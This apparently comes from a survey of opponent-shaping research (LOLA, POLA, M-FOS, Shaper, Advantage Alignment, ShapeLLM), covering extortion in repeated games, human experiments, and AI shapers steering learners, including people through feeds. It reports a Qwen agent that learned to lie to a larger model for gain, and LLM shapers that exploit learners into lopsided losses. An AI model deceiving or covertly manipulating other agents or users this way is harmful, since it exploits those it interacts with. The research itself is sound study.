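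In Hutter's analysis of the same game, a LOLA responder with a high enough look-ahead rate sometimes becomes less willing to accept $2, because refusals give the proposer a reason to offer $5. An SOS responder cannot learn to do this. It has only one parameter, and the first limit on $p$ forces that parameter to move in the same direction as LookAhead, which always favours acceptance. The same limit prevents a collision in the tandem game, but here it stops the responder from using refusals to get a better offer.

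A person who notices that a machine is steering them can try to steer it in return. A viewer who realises that watching one late-night clip brings ten more might spend a week skipping clips they would enjoy, so that the feed stops offering them. LOLA would model this viewer incorrectly because it assumes that people ignore the machine's learning. COLA assumes that the viewer predicts the machine's next update as accurately as the machine predicts theirs. Most people probably fall between these two extremes, and they may change abruptly when they notice the steering, a change that neither method models.

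### One learner described in different numbers

LOLA's third problem appears even when the learner is naive and the shaper knows the payoffs. In the earlier game of messages and answering time, Alice settled at $x=0.5$ with a look-ahead rate of 0.5. Suppose she recorded Bob's time in hours then and records it in minutes now. A minute is worth one sixtieth as much to her as an hour, and Bob's slope per minute is also one sixtieth as steep. Her shaping term is therefore 3,600 times smaller, and she settles at about $x=0.00014$, even though Bob and his options haven't changed.

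In this game Alice could correct the error by changing the look-ahead rate. The error is harder to correct when a policy has many parameters, because rewriting the policy in new parameters can rescale and mix the old ones in different ways. In *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022) rewrote the five-number policies of the iterated prisoner's dilemma so that some numbers affected several situations at once, while keeping the same behaviours available. LOLA then failed to find tit-for-tat. They also gave two neural networks different weights that made them behave identically. After a single LOLA update, the two networks behaved very differently from each other.

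Their repair, proximal LOLA (POLA), starts from another way of writing a gradient step. Such a step maximises a straight-line estimate of the payoff minus a penalty for the distance moved, where distance means the change in the parameters. POLA uses the actual payoff and penalises the change in behaviour:

$$\theta^1\leftarrow\arg\max_{\theta}\Big[V^1\big(\theta,\hat\theta^2(\theta)\big)-\beta\,D(\pi_{\theta^1},\pi_{\theta})\Big].$$

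$D$ measures how much the old and new policies' action probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Alice predicts Bob's response, $\hat\theta^2(\theta)$, by solving the same kind of problem for him, with his payoff and a penalty on changes in his behaviour. The choice between hours and minutes no longer matters, because both describe the same behaviour. Zhao and colleagues proved that if each problem has a single best solution, players who behave alike before the update will also behave alike after it, whatever parameters describe them.

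The exact update is usually too hard to compute, so the experiments used approximations. In the prisoner's dilemma with one round of memory, POLA found tit-for-tat with both five-number policies and neural networks. It also kept most of its success with the rewritten parameters. With networks that remembered the whole game, POLA pairs cooperated almost all the time, while LOLA pairs often learned to defect. The POLA agents also defected against a program that always defected, so they had learned to reciprocate.

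POLA is especially useful when Alice has to infer Bob's policy from his actions, because LOLA's update, unlike POLA's, depends on which parameters she picks for him, even among sets that produce the same policy. POLA agents that modelled each other from observed play did about as well in the prisoner's dilemma as those with direct access to each other's policies, and slightly worse in the Coin Game. Alice still needed to know Bob's payoffs and the rules of the game, and she usually had to simulate many games for each update.

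A person's learning has no given set of parameters. One psychologist might describe it with a learning rate and a few running values, another with the weights of a neural network, and both might predict today's choices equally well. A LOLA shaper could treat the person differently depending on which description its designers chose. POLA avoids that arbitrary choice, but it predicts that two learners with the same payoffs and the same current behaviour will change in the same way, which is doubtful for people. One viewer may open an app at night out of habit and another because they expect good videos. If the videos get worse, the second viewer may stop well before the first. POLA's penalty also treats equal shifts in probability as equally difficult, although breaking a nightly habit is probably harder than changing a brand of milk.

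None of the three methods solves all three problems. Zhao and colleagues point out that SOS and COLA still depend on the parameters and that POLA is not consistent when both players use it.

### What later methods still assume

Some later methods reduce arrogance by changing the shaper's goal. Levi and colleagues let an agent learn from experience whether to maximise its own payoff, the worse-off player's payoff, or equality between the players. In Chicken, two such agents learned to avoid the crash by dropping the selfish goal, but the same agent learned to keep that goal against a naive learner. An AI built this way might drop the selfish goal only with people who push back. The method also resets both players between episodes so that the agent can compare goals, which is impossible with a human learner.

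Other methods change the assumption about how the learner behaves. *LOQA* (2024) replaces the naive gradient step with another fixed rule, in which the opponent is more likely to choose actions with higher estimated value. Meulemans and colleagues' method works without access to the learner's policy or update rule, but their shaping problem assumes that the rule stays the same. A person who notices the steering and starts to resist would violate that assumption.

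Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, drop the assumed learning rule. Each of their agents plays half its games against another learning agent and half against a randomly chosen five-number policy, and must infer from the moves which kind it faces. The agents adapt within each game and also learn across games, so they can be learner and shaper at once. They learned to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds, but defected when the researchers told them who they were facing or removed the five-number opponents. Dropping the rule removes the inconsistency that COLA addressed, but what the agents can infer now depends on their training opponents, none of which were human.

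Another approach targets the learner's beliefs. In *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping*, Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026) studied games in which players have secret roles. The shaper estimates what each observer believes about its role, and chooses actions for their effect on those beliefs several steps later. It doesn't need to know the observer's internal parameters, but errors in its estimate can accumulate with each step it plans ahead. In one game the shaper won 10% of the time without shaping, 19% when it planned one step ahead, 21% with three steps and 7% with five. The results varied widely between runs, so the small gain from one step to three means little, but Sane and colleagues attribute the drop at five to accumulated error. Their analysis also suggests that the method is least reliable when an observer is almost certain of the shaper's role. They tested the shaper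 only against programs trained alongside it, and they leave open whether it would work on unfamiliar opponents, which would include any person.

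## Model-free opponent shaping and the extortion of naive learners

LOLA accounts for only one learning step ahead, and it requires the learner's payoffs and an assumption about how the learner updates. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) removed both limits with M-FOS, a method that finds by trial and error which sequence of policies leads a learner to behave in the way that gives the shaper the highest payoff. M-FOS earned far more than LOLA against naive learners, and against one opponent it arrived at extortion, a strategy that fixes the shaper's surplus at a multiple of the other player's. Researchers had already tested extortionate programs on people, who often refused to give in.

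### A game whose single move is a whole episode

M-FOS treats the learner's training as a game in its own right. Alice looks at the policies that she and Bob used in the last episode, which might be one long iterated prisoner's dilemma, and picks her policy for the next. They play it, and her return from the whole episode is her reward for that one move. Bob then updates his policy and Alice moves again, 100 times in all. In symbols, she solves

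$$\max_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}V^1(\theta^1_t,\theta^2_t)\Big],\qquad \theta^1_{t+1}\sim\pi_\phi(\cdot\mid\theta^1_t,\theta^2_t),\qquad \theta^2_{t+1}=f(\theta^1_t,\theta^2_t).$$

Here $\pi_\phi$ is Alice's outer policy, the rule she uses to choose her next policy, and $f$ is Bob's update rule. LOLA has to differentiate through $f$, whereas M-FOS has no access to $f$ and uses only the policies $f$ produces for Bob.

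After the 100 moves, a training algorithm adjusts $\phi$, replaces Bob with a new, randomly initialised learner, and starts again. Lu and colleagues tried two such algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method, makes choices more likely if high total reward followed them. A genetic algorithm makes random changes to many copies of the outer policy and keeps the best. With either, Alice can learn to give up reward in early episodes if this changes Bob in a way that increases her reward later.

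In the prisoner's dilemma, Alice still saw Bob's five probabilities after every update, though not his payoffs or his learning rule. In the Coin Game, she saw only what happened in the previous episode. She also needed many fresh learners, since the genetic algorithm alone compared 2,048 candidate outer policies at a time. A company using this method on people would have to practise on simulated people or on many real ones in turn.

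### Counting every later update

In the game of messages and answering time, Alice chooses a higher $x$ when she looks further ahead. Her payoff was $y-\tfrac{1}{2}x^2$, and each of Bob's updates moved $y$ half the remaining distance toward $x$. If she raises $x$ by one unit for a single round, $y$ is higher by 0.5 after Bob's next update, by 0.25 after the one following, and so on, for a total of 1. A small increase in $x$ lowers her payoff in that round by $x$ per unit, so she raises $x$ until this loss equals the future gain she counts. LOLA counts only the first 0.5, so Alice stopped at $x=0.5$, while a shaper that counts every later update goes on to $x=1$.

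| Updates Alice counts | $x$ and $y$ when settled | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (LOLA) | 0.5 | 0.375 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.469 | −0.75 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.492 | −0.875 |
| All | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |

The last row is the Stackelberg outcome. Compared with LOLA, full foresight raises her payoff by 0.125 and lowers Bob's by another 0.5. She also has to be patient, because if she sets $x=1$ when $y$ is still 0, she loses half a point in the first round, breaks even in the second, and is ahead overall only from the fourth.

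Levi and colleagues place other shaping algorithms on the same scale. The Good Shepherd, for example, simulates many naive updates by the learner before taking its own step, so it is closer to a Stackelberg leader than LOLA is.

### M-FOS against learning programs

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, where steady mutual cooperation gives each player −1 per round and mutual defection −2, Lu and colleagues reported these averages over 100 updates:

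| M-FOS's opponent | M-FOS | Opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 |

In the same experiments, LOLA scored −1.30 against the naive learner, which scored −1.52. Against M-FOS, the learner scored less than the −2 it could have secured by always defecting. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner became cooperative, then alternated between an extortion-like policy and plain defection. Because the learner updated in small steps, it was still cooperating after M-FOS had stopped. Deng and colleagues had theoretically described a similar weakness.

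To check that slow learning was the cause, Lu and colleagues gave M-FOS an opponent that could see M-FOS's next policy and use a thousand gradient steps to work out a near-perfect reply. M-FOS still averaged −0.71, now with policies close to extortion. Levi and colleagues point out that extortion is the Stackelberg strategy against a player who always gives the best reply. According to *AI Finds A Way*, the M-FOS researchers had not expected this result, since M-FOS had no prior knowledge of the strategy, which theorists had found only about ten years earlier. Meulemans and colleagues later used a different algorithm to train learning-aware agents against naive learners and obtained similar policies.

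All these learners had fixed payoffs, so the shaper changed only their policies.

### How extortion works

The theorists were Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*. They used the payoffs most common in the literature: 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 0 for cooperating with a defector. A player who remembers only the last round can choose her four probabilities so that, over a long game,

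$$s_A-1=\chi\,(s_B-1),$$

whatever Bob does. The scores $s_A$ and $s_B$ are averages per round, 1 is the score for mutual defection, and $\chi$ is the extortion factor. If $\chi$ is 3, every point that Bob earns above 1 brings Alice three.

One strategy with a factor of 3 looks like this:

| Result of the last round | Alice's probability of cooperating |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Alice cooperated, Bob defected | 1/2 |
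| Alice defected, Bob cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

Suppose that Bob always cooperates, and let $c$ be the share of rounds in which Alice does too. Only the first and third rows then apply, so

$$c=\tfrac{11}{13}\,c+\tfrac{7}{26}\,(1-c),$$

which gives $c=7/11$. In seven rounds out of eleven both players get 3, and in the other four Alice gets 5 and Bob gets 0. Her average is 41/11, or 3.73, and his is 21/11, or 1.91. Their surpluses over 1 are 2.73 and 0.91, a ratio of exactly 3. If Bob always defects instead, Alice soon stops cooperating for good and both get 1. His best reply is therefore to cooperate every time, although this also maximises her advantage.

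Alice needs to know the game's payoffs, but all she has to assume about Bob is that he seeks a higher score. Press and Dyson simulated a learner who followed the gradient of his own score against an extortioner with an extortion factor of 5. They varied which parts of his policy he could change most easily, a choice that can completely alter LOLA's results. The learner ended in full cooperation every time, scoring 1.59 points to the extortioner's 3.94, though Press and Dyson did not prove that this must always happen.

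A related strategy lets Alice set Bob's score at any level between 1 and 3, regardless of how he plays. By changing that level slowly, she could reward an arbitrary feature of his last 1,000 moves. If Bob learns by adjusting his play to raise his own score, he would gradually shift toward the behavior she rewards.

Press and Dyson thought that a player with a theory of mind could resist extortion. If Bob believes that Alice, who is extorting him, may change her strategy in response to his, the game becomes an Ultimatum game, in which he can refuse a small share in the hope of a better offer. Refusing lowers both players' payoffs, and it can't win him a better offer if she is running a fixed program.

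### Do people give in?

*Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) tested this on 60 biology students in Kiel and Hamburg. Each student played 60 rounds against one of four programs, using the payoffs above at ten cents a point. Students were not told that their opponent was a program or how long the game would last. Two programs were extortionate, the stronger with a factor of 3. The other two were generous, meaning that they forgave some defections and never earned more than their partner except by chance. Students could earn the most against any of the four by always cooperating.

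The extortioners earned more than the people they played, but they made only 19 and 21 cents a round, while the generous programs made about 24. If everyone had cooperated fully, the stronger extortioner would have made 37 cents. People cooperated with the extortioners in 34.2% of rounds and with the generous programs in 67.7%. In the last ten rounds, a third of the people facing an extortioner never cooperated, compared with one in thirty of those facing a generous program.

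Refusing to cooperate punished the program but also cost the person money. When people cooperated 10% less with the stronger extortioner, they lost 1.1 cents a round and the program lost 2.9 cents. Hilbe and colleagues note that this ratio is close to that found in experiments where people can pay to fine one another. Over half the participants said afterwards that a concern for equality had affected their decisions.

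In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022) used the same data to test whether people had behaved as naive learners. They simulated two learners. The first was selfish, and adopted a slightly different strategy whenever it scored higher. The second tried to raise the joint total when the two scores were close, and to narrow the gap when they were not. The selfish learner came to cooperate with both the strong extortioner and the strong generous program. The students' cooperation began at about 31% with both programs, but ended at 85% with the generous one and 33% with the extortioner. Only the second learner reproduced this failure to cooperate fully with extortion.

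This result is consistent with people improving their position step by step, as a naive learner does, but improving something other than their earnings. Press and Dyson assume that Bob's payoff is his score in the game, and their strategy fails if he also minds being treated unfairly. M-FOS does not need this assumption, because it learns from the responses it gets. If it trained on people like these students, it might well learn that generosity earns it more.

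Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) found the opposite in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*. They had 256 students play either the strong extortioner or the strong generous program for 60 or 500 rounds, and told half of them that they were facing a computer program. Among students who played 500 rounds and had been told, the extortioner averaged 2.94 points per round and the generous program 2.26. These students' cooperation with the extortioner rose from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100, and in the final 60 rounds it averaged 3.13 points, more than the score for mutual cooperation. Neither the longer game nor the disclosure was enough on its own. Cooperation with the extortioner fell over 500 rounds when students were not told they were facing a program.

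So telling people that they faced a machine made them easier to extort. Wang and colleagues suggest that people demand less fairness from a machine than from a person. But these students were told they faced a "fixed computer program", while the others were told only that their opponent was fixed, which could mean the same person throughout. Some of those told about the program may have cooperated because they saw no point in resisting an opponent that would never change. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. If the second is the main one, people would put up more resistance to an AI shaper that visibly adapts to them.

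In later experiments, people played each other. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, Becks and Milinski (2019) found play resembling extortion when a player could win a €10 bonus for finishing at least 10% ahead. Partners punished extortioners by defecting, but this did not make them more cooperative, and extortion was profitable only because of the bonus. Without a bonus, about half the pairs included a player whose behaviour fitted a generous strategy. In *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, D’Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) report that people try to extort but succeed only in games where extortion can be part of a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. In other games, their attempts ended cooperation.

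Extortion seems to work best when the victim is easy to replace. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, 29 players could replace a partner. The 13 who turned to extortion earned 27.1 cents while their partners earned 16.1, and the other 16 players earned 22.1. The players chose whether to extort, so the gap between the extortioners and the other 16 may partly reflect other differences between them. Still, a platform with millions of users is more like a player who can replace a partner than like the programs in the earlier studies, which had one student each.

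None of these experiments measured whether people's preferences changed. They recorded how often people cooperated, and cooperation could have risen in the 500-round games because people better estimated what it earns. The programs also followed fixed rules instead of learning from the people they played. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* lists shaping humans with M-FOS as a question for future work, and notes that the artificial learners M-FOS exploited never punished it the way some people punish extortioners.

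### Shaper and longer games

M-FOS uses one network to choose a policy between episodes and a second to play the game, an arrangement that is hard to train in larger games. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2024) replaces the two with a single recurrent network called Shaper, whose memory carries over between episodes and resets only when a new learner arrives. Shaper can therefore use both what has happened in the current episode, which it needs to retaliate, and how the learner has changed since the first episode.

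The second kind of memory, of earlier episodes, matters when a learner stops learning. When Khan and colleagues froze the learner's policy after two episodes, Shaper switched from shaping it to exploiting it and scored an average of −0.8 a round. Without that memory, it scored −1.25.

In a prisoner's dilemma with many more rounds than sampled games usually have, Shaper averaged −0.1 against naive learners and left them with −2.8. M-FOS averaged −0.6 and left them with −2.3. A score of −2.8 means the learner cooperated with a defector in about nine rounds out of ten, which a person would almost certainly notice.

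The learner fared much better in a game where two agents walk around a grid and collect "cooperate" and "defect" tokens. When they meet, the mix of tokens each one carries sets its probability of cooperating. Two naive learners earned 5.56 each, but when Shaper played a naive learner, Shaper earned 22.44 and the learner 21.49. In the first 20 episodes, Shaper picked up nearly all the tokens, especially the "defect" ones, so the learner had mostly "cooperate" tokens to choose from. These brought it some reward, and it kept collecting them. Shaper influenced what the learner learned by restricting its options, as a recommender system does when it leaves items out of a feed.

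Khan and colleagues also found a flaw in the Coin Game, where M-FOS had earned 44 points to a naive learner's −25. A well-trained shaper could reach every coin first, so a new learner never got a chance to learn. High scores in that game may therefore come from blocking a learner as well as from shaping it.

### Is there a stable balance between shapers?

M-FOS's win over LOLA counts against the LessWrong essay's suggestion, based on second-order LOLA, that the arms race between shapers would be short. It also shows that a wide search over strategies can find a way to exploit LOLA, which Foerster and colleagues had left as an open question.

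Whether M-FOS exploited LOLA depended on how M-FOS was trained. Lu and colleagues' main results give the better of their two training algorithms for each pairing. The genetic algorithm found the strategy that beats LOLA, whereas the version trained with PPO scored −1.03 to LOLA's −1.02, which is ordinary cooperation. LOLA appeared safe against second-order LOLA and PPO because neither method found its weakness.

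In Chicken, the advantage went to whichever player committed first. M-FOS had to begin with a random policy, while LOLA tends to drive straight after a single update, so M-FOS could only swerve and lost by −0.94 to 0.87. When Lu and colleagues also let M-FOS choose its first policy, it won by 0.5 to −1.5.

There is better evidence for a balance between shapers that train together. Two M-FOS agents cooperated almost fully after training that began with naive opponents and gradually replaced them with other M-FOS agents. Meulemans and colleagues' agents extorted naive learners but cooperated fully with each other. Weis and colleagues showed how such cooperation can arise. They trained agents to extort a frozen agent that still adapts to its opponent within a game, then trained two of these extortioners against each other. Each pushed the other toward cooperation during the games, their updates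 reinforced the change, and both became cooperative.

Shapers that have not trained together do much worse. Khan and colleagues trained Shaper and M-FOS only against naive learners, then paired them in the grid game with no further training. Shaper scored 7.32 and M-FOS scored 5.08, about what two naive learners would score, while two copies of either method scored around 16 each. Two copies of the Good Shepherd scored nothing. A balance that depends on joint training offers little protection to a person, who faces an already trained shaper without having trained against it.

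Changing the shaper's reward worked more reliably. The Cooperative AI Foundation reports that when M-FOS's designers rewarded it for the average payoff of both players, it led every opponent they tested into steady mutual cooperation.

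## Advantage Alignment and shaping between language-model agents

LOLA uses second derivatives to work out how Alice's policy affects Bob's next update. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, where each policy consists of five numbers, these derivatives form a table with 25 entries. For two language models with 7 billion parameters each, the full table would have about $5\times10^{19}$ entries. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) calls LOLA impractical for such models for this reason. LOQA and Advantage Alignment, both from 2024, avoid this problem because they work with what Bob's actions are worth to him instead of with his parameters.

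### Changing what an action is worth

A player's action value, written $Q$, is the total reward the player can expect after taking a given action now and playing as usual afterwards. *LOQA* assumes that Bob chooses actions with probabilities that grow exponentially with their value to him:

$$\pi^2(b\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q^2(s,b)}}{\sum_{b'}e^{Q^2(s,b')}}.$$

Suppose cooperating is worth half a point more to Bob than defecting, so he cooperates 62% of the time. If Alice starts answering cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection, the gap might grow to 2 points, and he would cooperate 88% of the time. Alice estimates from sampled games how her policy changes Bob's action values, so she doesn't have to simulate his updates.

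In the Coin Game, LOQA agents trained in two hours on one graphics processor, while POLA agents took eight hours. LOQA agents averaged 0.30 points when playing each other, compared with 0.35 for full cooperation, and lost only 0.05 points on average against an agent that always defected.

The assumption covers any learner whose choices follow its action values, no matter how it learned those values. It is a poor fit for a person with a strong habit, because habitual behaviour can continue after its value has fallen.

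### The Advantage Alignment formula

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduced the method to a single extra term. The term uses each player's advantage, which measures how much better the moves in one round were for that player than its average prospects in that situation:

$$A^i(s,a,b)=Q^i(s,a,b)-V^i(s).$$

If Bob can expect 10 points on average, and 12 after the moves he and Alice have just made, his advantage for the round is +2.

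An ordinary learner makes a move more likely when its own advantage is positive and less likely when it is negative. Alice uses an adjusted advantage instead:

$$A^{*}_t=A^1_t+\beta\gamma\Big(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A^1_k\Big)A^2_t.$$

The sum in brackets is Alice's accumulated advantage from earlier rounds, with recent rounds counting for more. $A^2_t$ is Bob's advantage in the current round. The weight $\beta$ represents how sharply Bob's choices respond to his action values.

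The product follows from the assumption about Bob. If Bob's move in round 3 was good for Alice, she wants him to make it more often, and he will if it becomes worth more to him. Its value to him includes everything that happens afterwards, so she can raise that value by treating him well from round 4 onward. If the move was bad for her, she can lower its value by treating him badly.

A small example shows all four combinations of signs. Let $\beta=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, and suppose Alice's advantage was +1 or −1 in the one earlier round. Cooperating now has an advantage of −0.5 for Alice and +1 for Bob, and defecting has the opposite signs.

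| Alice's last round | Her move now | Her own advantage | Bob's advantage | Adjusted advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Cooperate | −0.5 | +1 | +0.31 |
| Good | Defect | +0.5 | −1 | −0.31 |
| Bad | Cooperate | −0.5 | +1 | −1.31 |
| Bad | Defect | +0.5 | −1 | +1.31 |

An ordinary learner would use only the third column and learn to defect. With the adjusted advantage, Alice learns to cooperate after a good round and defect after a bad one, which is close to tit-for-tat. This requires a large enough weight. With $\beta=0.5$, the adjusted advantage of cooperating after a good round would be about −0.1, and she would still learn to defect.

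Duque and colleagues' agents learned a policy similar to tit-for-tat in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. The researchers also prove that LOQA's shaping term differs from Advantage Alignment's only by a scaling factor, and that LOLA's has a similar form under a condition on how the policies are parameterised. They further prove that Advantage Alignment's shaping term vanishes at any Nash equilibrium. Constant mutual defection is such an equilibrium, so the term does not push two players who already always defect toward cooperation.

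The method also worked with more than two players. In Commons Harvest, seven agents gather apples that grow back only if other apples remain nearby. Duque and colleagues placed five copies of their best agent with two greedy ones. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a greedy benchmark scores 1, the copies averaged 1.63, while the best alternative method reached 0.94.

Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, trained five companies and three investors in a simulated economy that faces a century of climate risk. Each company chose how much of its capital to spend on reducing that risk. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment finished with more total wealth than ordinary learners and spent less on mitigation. But the default simulation was barely a social dilemma until the researchers multiplied a parameter for the effectiveness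 of mitigation by 70, so the result is better evidence about the algorithm than about investors.

### What the shaper still has to know

Alice needs Bob's advantage only during training, and the published algorithm calculates it from the rewards he actually receives. *LOQA* suggests that she could use her own estimate of his action values instead. Once trained, she acts on what she observes in the game. In their negotiation experiments, Duque and colleagues made both players' valuations public because the method would otherwise have had an unfair edge over ordinary learners.

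*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) presents DUOS, a method that also needs private information only during training. A neural network learns how Alice should update her policy after each 20-round match. When she meets a new opponent, the network receives her payoffs, her policy, and the moves and points she observed. It does not receive Bob's rewards, policy or learning rule.

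Over 50 matches of the prisoner's dilemma, a naive learner's cooperation with DUOS rose from about half of rounds to 92.9%, while DUOS's own cooperation fell to 16.4%. When Lee and colleagues reran the games with DUOS fixed at its final policy from the first match, the learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. The learner's cooperation therefore depended on how DUOS changed over time, not just on its final policy. In the more complex Coin Game, DUOS behaved like an ordinary learner and did no shaping.

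Lee and colleagues planned to compare DUOS with LOQA and Advantage Alignment, but left both out because neither passed their reproduction checks. The failed checks are a reason for caution, especially because the main papers reporting success with the two methods share several authors.

### Language models that reward and retaliate

Piche and colleagues first showed that ordinary reinforcement learning makes language models greedy. Models from several families cooperated some of the time in the prisoner's dilemma before training but stopped cooperating during it, even though the researchers had labeled the moves A and B instead of "cooperate" and "defect".

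They then used Advantage Alignment to train Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter language model. One of their games, Trust-and-Split, is closer to conversation than most shaping experiments. Each player gets a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. Each of ten coins is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. The players exchange free-form messages, then each proposes how many coins to take. The game reveals the hands and proposals before the next round, so a player can punish a lie.

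Two greedy agents split the coins evenly and average 27.5 points. If the coins always go to the player who values them more, both average 50. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment averaged 41.6 with copies of themselves. Against greedy agents, they averaged 26.2 to their opponents' 30.0, so they lost little by being willing to cooperate. They also took some advantage of agents that cooperated unconditionally, averaging 44.9 while those agents averaged 37.1.

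Piche and colleagues tested shaping by freezing a trained agent and letting a new copy of the language model Qwen learn against it by ordinary reinforcement learning. The new copy learned to cooperate. The shaper had access only to what had happened in the game, and the learner's policy changed while its payoffs stayed the same.

In a different pairing, Qwen trained against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model from OpenAI, and learned to claim that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get more coins. The larger model, running at low reasoning effort, accepted the claim. The lie changed the larger model's proposals but not its parameters, so Qwen exploited a fixed opponent by deceiving it and did not shape its training.

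The method is still unreliable. Two of eight Qwen training runs ended with the agents acting greedily. With the same settings, all three runs on another model, Olmo3 7B, broke down and produced malformed text.

### A language model that exploits another's training

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* tests whether one language model can exploit another while the other is learning. Both players were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model from Google. The researchers adapted M-FOS and Shaper into a method called ShapeLLM, which replaces Shaper's recurrent memory with text in the prompt.

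Each prompt listed the points for every outcome and asked for a one-letter move. Both agents saw the moves from the previous round, and the shaper also saw a running count of how often each outcome had occurred, such as "CC: 1, CD: 1, DC: 2, DD: 3". The count carried over from one episode to the next, so the shaper could see signs that the learner was changing. The shaper knew the learner's payoffs from the prompt but had no access to the learner's parameters or update rule.

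A trial consisted of five episodes of 20 rounds, with five games running in parallel. After every episode, the learner updated its parameters using PPO to earn more points per episode. As in M-FOS, the shaper updated only at the end of the trial, to increase its total over all five episodes. In both models, training adjusted a small set of added parameters and left most of the original ones unchanged.

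The games had these payoffs, with the shaper's first:

| Game (first move / second move) | Both first | Shaper first, learner second | Shaper second, learner first | Both second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (cooperate / defect) | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Matching pennies (heads / tails) | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| Chicken (swerve / straight) | 2, 2 | 1, 3 | 3, 1 | −5, −5 |
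| Stag Hunt (stag / hare) | 4, 4 | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Cooperative dilemma (cooperate / defect) | 6, 3 | 0, 4 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

After training, each pair played 100 more games, with these average points per round:

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03, 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
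| Stag Hunt | 1.30, 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Cooperative dilemma | 1.00, 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

The researchers also changed the letters that stood for the learner's moves, which varied its probability of choosing the first move at the start of training from about 25% to 75%. Across these learners, the shaper averaged 3.97 in the prisoner's dilemma, 0.98 in matching pennies and 2.98 in Chicken.

The prisoner's dilemma result goes further than extortion, which leaves the other player better off for cooperating. The scores of 3.96 and 0.10 imply that the learner cooperated while the shaper defected in about 97% of rounds, although the learner could have guaranteed itself at least 1 point a round by always defecting. During training, the shaper cut its cooperation sharply, held it steady for a while to keep the learner cooperating, and then slowly cut it further. A likely reason the learner did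 not recover is that it had almost stopped defecting, so it rarely experienced the gain from doing so. A person could work out that gain from the payoff table without first defecting.

In Chicken, the shaper played aggressively early on and forced the learner to swerve. In matching pennies, the shaper won about equally often with heads and with tails, so the learner must have played both about equally often overall while becoming predictable from round to round. The researchers cut the learner's learning rate in this game to a tenth of its usual value because naive learners otherwise settled on fixed moves. The lower rate may have made the learner easier to exploit.

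The shaper's extra information does not explain these results. When the researchers gave one of two naive learners a count of outcomes within the current episode, both players still scored 1.00 in the prisoner's dilemma. In Chicken, the better-informed player did well with one set of letters and badly with another. The shaper still exploited its opponent when the researchers changed the prompt, although presenting the payoffs as a table reduced its score in the prisoner's dilemma to 3.50.

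Two things limit how far the results generalise. The researchers adjusted the shaper's training settings for individual games and opponents, and they tested each shaper on the learner it had trained with. The experiments therefore show that a shaper can steer a particular learner over a long training run, but not that it could steer an unfamiliar one.

In the last two games, the same method helped the learner. In the Stag Hunt, 90% of naive pairs settled on hunting hare, while every pair with a shaper learned to hunt stag. In the cooperative dilemma, the researchers doubled the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation and left the learner's payoffs unchanged, and the learner's score rose from 1.00 to 2.86. They decided against rewarding the shaper for the sum of both scores because, at equilibrium, the shaper would then have cooperated while the learner defected.

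### Learning within a conversation

The learners in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* adapted through reinforcement learning, which updated their parameters. A language model can also adapt in context, responding to earlier text in its prompt while its parameters stay fixed. Weis and colleagues trained agents to extort an agent with frozen parameters that adapted in a similar way, using its record of the current game. They argue that this vulnerability to extortion should extend to large language models, which also learn in context. However, their agents were small models trained only on the prisoner's dilemma, and they lost what they had learned about an opponent when the game ended.

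A language model acting as the shaper would also need to follow what the other player is learning. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) tested this ability in a repeated game of hide-and-seek. The opponents were algorithms with explicit beliefs about the model's next move, so the researchers could compare the model's guesses about those beliefs with the actual values. When OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was given the opponent's current belief, it chose the best reply in 96.3% of 54 decisions, up from 66.7% without it. When GPT-5.4 had to infer beliefs from past moves, its squared error was about twice that of always answering 50%.

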